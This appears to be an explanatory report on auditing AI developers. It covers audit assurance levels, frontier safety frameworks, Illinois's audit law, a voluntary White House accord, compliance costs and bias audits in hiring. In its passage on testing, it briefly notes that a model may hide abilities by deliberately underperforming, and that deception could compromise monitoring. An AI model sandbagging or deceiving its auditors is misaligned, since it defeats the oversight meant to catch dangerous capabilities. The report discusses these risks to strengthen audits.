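| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
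| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, test logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

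At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about what they can't test. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that staff followed the release procedure, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant for situations where nobody can assume honesty, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

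The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 the researchers expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

Even AAL-1 was rare at the time. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and they usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. According to the proposal, one of the first AAL-1 audits was the testing organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In some fields, such a limited check wouldn't count as an audit.

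The proposal's 48 authors include staff from METR and the testing companies Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could gain business or influence from it. The levels are still useful because they make an auditor state what the audit could not have detected. Nobody has yet shown that two teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion.

### What had developers promised?

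After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere's lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

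Internal audit was almost absent from the twelve frameworks. Seven scored zero on it, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Banks, by contrast, have long had separate risk managers and internal auditors.

The wording would also make the frameworks hard for an outsider to audit. Many say that the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Suppose a test finds that a model can help design a chemical weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. If the framework says only that the company may consider a delay, an auditor can't show that the company broke its promise. Every framework also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together.

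Some of this vagueness is understandable, because nobody knows exactly what future models will be able to do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies had the most room to improve in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the best practices there would score 75%, while the median was 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, combining them would score only 39%, which suggests that the whole industry lacked good methods for measuring danger.

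The scores reflect only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with excellent internal auditors would score zero if its framework didn't mention them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their criteria come from a method that one of them helped to develop. They published the reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to any passage they overlooked. The companies may have revised their frameworks since the review came out in December 2025.

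### What will Illinois require?

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The audits start a year later.

#### Who needs an audit?

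The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. President Biden's revoked reporting rule used the same computing threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group can qualify. A hospital software vendor that only buys access to a frontier model doesn't need an audit.

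A large developer must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

#### What do the auditors check?

From the same date, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers topics such as dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The auditors check whether the developer has met these requirements and the related duties to publish information about new models. They also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

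The framework covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to result from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI commits without supervision, or a loss of control over the model. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would not normally count, although *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it in one of its four kinds of risk.

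The Act's text limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks and publication, although Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore have to check that the framework deals with incidents, but not that the company reported them to the state on time.

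The most important limit is that developers write their own frameworks. Illinois prescribes the topics a framework must cover but not how much risk is acceptable, much as European law lets online platforms set the benchmarks for their own audits. A company could therefore get a good audit report by following a weak framework.

#### What will the public see?

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements. It must also list the auditors, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but should generally explain what kind of information it removed and why. The state's Attorney General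 and its emergency management agency also appear to be entitled only to a redacted copy.

These reports would make audits easier to compare, because readers should be able to tell whether an auditor interviewed 40 employees or just read a folder of policies. The state will also publish a registry of the large developers that have filed yearly disclosure statements, but it will not list their models.

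#### What happens after a bad report?

New York City's hiring law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after publishing an alarming result. In Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though only the Attorney General can bring a case. The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for a larger one.

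The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is almost impossible for a developer to break a promise that it "may consider" pausing training, unlike a commitment to pause when a model passes a particular test. California has a similar penalty, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation there.

### What did six companies promise the White House?

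On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Elon Musk of xAI signed for SpaceX. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, which had published safety frameworks, did not sign.

Mascellino reports that the Accord has four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
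- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts

This closely resembles the three lines of defense model that banks use, with an outside auditor added. If the companies follow through, they will have the internal checks that most of the published frameworks left out. The committee matters too, because an internal team that reports only to the head of product development could struggle to delay a launch.

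The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

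The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. This could be useful if the companies let them criticise the drafts, but they would then be auditing against standards they had helped to write. Internal standards could also differ between companies, so a favourable report on one developer might mean less than a critical report on another.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the Accord's commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. There is also no deadline for publishing the auditor's findings. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

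The Accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because a voluntary agreement probably doesn't meet the state's conditions for a substitute. A developer can meet its duties in Illinois by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved for this purpose, but only if it requires comparable independent audits.

### Can outside auditors verify these practices?

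The main argument for outside auditors is that some of the evidence for a developer's claims has to stay secret, so the public can't check them from published information. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that AI auditors could examine this evidence and report conclusions that others rely on, as financial auditors and professional security testers already do. But AI auditors lack the long-established rules and large profession that financial auditors can draw on.

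#### Are there enough qualified people?

A newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objects that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". This exaggerates only slightly. Some organisations test frontier models, and some firms audit companies' internal controls, but few people are expert in both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither kind of expertise is enough to assess every aspect of an AI system.

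Illinois lets an audit firm hire the technical experts it lacks, which is a sensible way to start, but the state doesn't require accreditation. California's criteria for designating expert auditors are due only on the day the Illinois audits begin. The companies in the Accord agreed on their hiring deadline less than a month before it. They may well choose testers they already know, who understand the models but depend on them for access and sometimes for funding.

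Government inspectors could fill part of the gap, and Stein and colleagues recommend using them for the most critical risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mostly private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with new models. But it also says governments would probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits, which would address the gravest risks, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to.

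#### Are the tests good enough?

A test that finds no problems is weak evidence that a frontier model is safe. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the test may not measure the danger it is supposed to measure. A model may also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly. When testers try to break a model's safeguards, the results depend on the testers' skill.

Auditors can reach more reliable conclusions when they check what people did. They can read the record of a release decision, ask the safety team whether anyone overruled it, and repeat the test on which the decision depended. The framework scores are consistent with this, since the industry's best practices came much closer to meeting the criteria for governance than those for measuring risk. But auditors may settle for this easier part of the work, as auditors of large online platforms often have.

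#### Can a yearly audit keep up?

The Illinois audits share a weakness with New York's in that a change to the system doesn't trigger a new audit. A developer could release a new model the day after its audit and wait almost a year for the next. It would have to publish its own risk assessment of that model, but no outsider would have to check the assessment at the time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would instead attach conditions to each finding. A finding about a model would lapse as soon as the developer changed the model substantially. Auditors would regularly examine slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release. They would also return after a major release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the model's behaviour between audits. Illinois requires only regular audits, which suit internal controls better than they suit models.

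#### What standard should auditors apply?

The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can specify how an auditor should collect evidence and handle conflicts of interest, but they don't determine how much risk from a frontier model is too much.

Desai similarly criticizes the Accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from the stricter requirements she recommends. But *Frontier AI Auditing*, most of whose authors don't work for audit firms, also calls for accreditation and stricter rules on independence.

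Illinois law has stricter independence rules than the Accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the law sets no waiting period for people who move between the two. It also doesn't specify whether selling consultancy to the developer counts as a financial interest. At AAL-3, the proposal would have someone other than the developer pay the auditor.

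For now, outside auditors can probably tell whether a cooperative developer followed its own rules, if they have several months and access to staff and records. They are much less able to catch a developer that tries to deceive them. According to the proposal itself, AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are unlikely to detect fraud. The higher levels depend on continuous access, which neither Illinois nor the Accord requires.

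## What do audits cost, and whom do they shut out?

The companies that Illinois will require to commission audits have yearly revenues above $500 million, so they can easily afford an auditor. A ten-person firm that sells hospitals a patient-ranking tool may not be able to. The price for such a firm is hard to predict because most auditors quote privately, and many of the people who publish figures sell audits or compliance advice.

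### What does each model cost?

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, helped estimate the cost of the EU AI Act for the European Commission and explained its figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the certifier plans to charge for Annex VII assessments if it becomes a notified body. Langley's *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (2026) gives the prices that one firm, Bias Audit USA, charges for hiring audits. SHRM's article *AI Bias Audits Are Coming* (March 2024) quotes Pandologic, a recruitment software vendor that had paid for an audit. The figures for self-assessment and registration are rough ranges from *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a guide by the software company SoftwareSeni.

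| Model | What the money pays for | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | A new quality management system for high-risk AI | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | CEPS, 2021 |
| Internal | Self-assessment under the AI Act | €30,000–70,000 | SoftwareSeni, undated |
| Third-party | New York bias audit of one hiring tool | $1,950 | Langley, 2026 |
| Third-party | Audit of a hiring vendor's products | $20,000–75,000 | SHRM, 2024 |
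| Certification | Annex VII application, up to ten sites | €6,535 | BSI, 2025 |
| Certification | Annex VII assessment | €2,390 a day for the quality system; €4,356 a day for documentation, at least three days | BSI, 2025 |
| Registry | Registration in the EU database | €5,000–10,000 | SoftwareSeni, undated |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't seem to have a public price list. BSI's Annex VII list suggests that certifiers quote individually because the number of days depends on the client's staff, sites, AI systems and existing certificates. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time a registry entry takes. SoftwareSeni's range looks high for filling in a form, but it may include legal advice.

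The two New York prices differ so much partly because they cover different work. Pandologic's auditor examined several models and recreated the ways customers used them, while the cheaper audit covers a single tool. Langley lists estimating applicants' sex or race as extra work, although the city's rules forbid auditors from using such estimates. An employer that chooses an auditor by price could get an audit that breaks the rules.

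### Would the AI Act cost €30 billion?

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, claimed that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected that the Center had misused its research. The Center had apparently taken CEPS's estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which by itself would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The full 17% also applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements.

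The Center's figure for small businesses is easier to defend. The Center put the cost of one high-risk product at "up to €400,000". CEPS called this too high, but its own upper estimate for a new quality system and a year's maintenance is €401,400. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, the Center's analyst, defended counting the quality system. Commission staff replied that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already have one. But start-ups are the least likely to have one already.

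Estimates have not converged since, and all of them are still forecasts. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German industry association's figure of more than €200,000 for certification. Jori (2026), in *Real EU AI Act Compliance Cost for a 5-Person Startup*, estimates the whole first year of compliance at €50,000 to €80,000 or more for a high-risk system with an outside assessment.

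### The same cost in two firms

Suppose a ten-person firm has revenue of €1 million and a large company has €500 million. Both need a new quality system, and both hire BSI for five days on it and the minimum three days on documentation. BSI would charge €34,273, including the application fee and the lowest annual management fee. The ten-person firm would presumably get the 15% discount for small companies and pay €29,132.

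| Cost | Share of the ten-person firm's revenue | Share of the large company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system, at CEPS's lower estimate | 19.3% | 0.04% |
| Maintaining it for a year | 7.1% | 0.01% |
| BSI's assessment | 2.9% | 0.007% |

The large company would probably need more assessment days, but even a bill ten times as large would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. The small firm's main problem is the cost of preparation, which is more than six times BSI's fee. Faveri and Auld note that demands for information, as well as fixed costs, can be a barrier for small firms. In a ten-person company, the engineer who writes the documentation may be the only person who can fix the product.

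The European Commission's 2021 assessment concluded that the EU AI Act would not affect most small firms, because its main obligations cover only high-risk uses, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise's *AI Act*.

### What happened to medical devices?

The closest measured case of certification affecting a whole industry is the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. It tightened the rules after the PIP scandal and required manufacturers to seek new certificates for many devices already on the market. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, according to the Council of the European Union.

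#### Delay

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 notified bodies designated under the regulation. By the end of February 2026 they had received 31,902 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates. The difference overstates the queue, because nearly 10,000 applications were for changes to existing certificates. Of the notified bodies that had certified both a quality system and a product, 51% took 13 to 18 months to do so after signing the contract, and another 41% took longer.

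Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of their submissions were complete. In a 2025 survey, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the process time and notified bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. These figures come from notified bodies, which have a reason to blame their clients. The wait for a quality-system certificate didn't improve between the two surveys, and the share of notified bodies taking 13 to 18 months rose from 51% to 62%.

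#### Exit and deterrence

In a study for the Commission, the consultancy EY found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges. Another 17% had stopped making devices, citing certification costs and paperwork (RAPS, *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*). Four industry associations surveyed companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2025 and found product withdrawals especially among makers of orphan devices, which treat rare conditions (The FDA Group, *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe’s MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*).

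Deterrence is harder to measure, because a product that nobody launches leaves no record. *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance* (Law, 2025) describes a survey in which the trade association MedTech Europe asked 138 device manufacturers where they launch first. The number choosing the EU had fallen by 33% among large manufacturers and 19% among smaller ones, according to Citeline's *How Cost And Timeline Uncertainty Plague Medtech In The EU*. The smaller fall doesn't mean that small firms coped better, since they may have no other market to launch in, while a large manufacturer can launch in the United States first.

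Companies that want lighter rules supplied much of this evidence, but the reported costs were substantial across the surveys. Some bad products should disappear if certification works, but the surveys don't show how many of the lost devices were unsafe, ineffective or simply unprofitable.

#### Later reforms

In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move existing medical devices to the new rules. This kept useful products available but left them under the older, weaker checks for longer. A 2026 regulation set the first maximum timelines for notified bodies, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. Deadlines help small manufacturers plan, but an understaffed notified body might meet them by checking less.

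The AI Act will probably cause a smaller rush, because it exempts many existing systems and lets most Annex III providers assess their own systems. The risk is greater for AI in medical devices, which depends on notified bodies that already have queues.

### Can an audit help to sell a product?

A certificate could pay for itself if customers prefer certified products, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Telling them that a reliable agency had certified the adviser had almost no effect on their trust or how much they invested. Learning whether an investment had succeeded mattered much more. The researchers also cite earlier work in which seals on shopping websites did increase trust, and a survey in which about 71% of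 investors with experience of automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may value certificates more when asked about them than when making a decision.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. They were 6.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it had an independent bias audit, and 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%. An employer that wants to attract applicants would therefore gain more from reducing wrongful rejections this much than from an audit, although it might need an audit to discover the problem.

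Neither experiment involved hospitals or employers buying software, whose purchasing departments may care more about certificates than individuals do. Pandologic's head of marketing told SHRM that the company wanted to share its audit results with customers and had learned from the auditor's questions. These benefits are plausible, but a head of marketing has an interest in promoting the company.

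### What relief can small firms get?

Lower fees for the same check don't reduce safety. BSI plans discounts of 10% to 20% for micro, small and medium-sized companies, but this would save the ten-person firm in the example above only about €5,000.

Simpler documentation addresses the larger cost. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), small and medium-sized firms can prepare the AI Act's technical documentation using simplified templates that notified bodies must accept. They can also scale their quality systems to their size, and they face lower maximum fines. The Digital Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the extension, welcomes it in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). When the Commission proposed the extension, Eunews (2025) reported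 expected savings of at least €225 million a year.

Shorter documentation can omit what an assessor needs. If the vendor of the care-programme algorithm had written only that it "identifies patients who need help", the assessor might never have learned that it predicted cost. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the changes as preserving the same protection of fundamental rights, but this is an aim that nobody can test until the duties apply. A company's size is also a poor guide to the harm it could do, since ten people can build software that ranks millions of patients.

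Regulatory sandboxes let companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Each EU country must have at least one by 2 August 2027, and the Commission's AI Office may open another with priority for small firms and small mid-caps, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus also allows more testing in real conditions outside sandboxes. Such tests can reveal faults that earlier tests missed, as the Smart Check pilot did, but they can also expose people to a system before anyone has established that it is safe, a risk that the applicants in that pilot bore.

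Several customers can also share an audit of a common product. An auditor who spoke to CFO (2023) advised small employers in New York to have the vendor arrange the audit, because such employers don't have enough data for a proper one of their own. Sharing saves money, but pooled results can hide what happens at a particular employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions that used software from the vendor pymetrics. An earlier study had reported only combined results, but when the researchers analysed each position separately, they found about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black applicants. A shared audit should therefore also report results for each employer or position that has enough data.

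### Can affected people use the results?

An affordable audit may still be useless to the people it is supposed to protect. Job applicants in New York, for example, struggle to find and interpret the published impact ratios.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand such figures. They gave 35 job seekers and 35 human resources employees a dashboard showing the impact ratio and three other fairness measures for a fictitious job-matching system. The dashboard included explanations, examples and coloured scales, which the New York reports generally lack. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group with the worst results for a characteristic they chose. But the median score on a test of what the measures meant was 40% before they used the dashboard and only 43% afterwards. The professionals did no better than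 the job seekers, and people who felt they understood the measures often didn't.

The measures are easy to confuse. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition low ratios suggest discrimination. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measures on AI labels would overwhelm end users or fail to interest them. There seem to be no comparable tests with patients or benefit claimants.

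Journalists, unions and patient groups may be more realistic readers. Peljto and colleagues report that Nieuwenhuizen, who studied the Dutch register, recommends writing for such intermediaries if the goal is to let outsiders hold organisations to account. These groups can compare many cases and pay for expert help, but they can't contest every individual decision.

To contest a decision, an applicant needs information about her own case. Suppose she scores 58 when the cut-off is 60, and the published impact ratio for women is 0.75. She knows that the tool selects women less often, but not whether it treated her unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that would estimate how many points she lost because of details that stand in for sex or race. An estimate of three points would put her above the cut-off and give her a specific reason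 to ask for a review. The software could also send her application to a human before the employer rejected her. But she would depend on the employer to give her the estimate, which could also help her sue.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, offering job seekers a human review after rejection raised the chance that they chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a bias audit. The effect of human review was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't know how often a review would succeed. Still, the results suggest that applicants would not accept an audit, or even a more accurate tool, as a substitute for the right to appeal.
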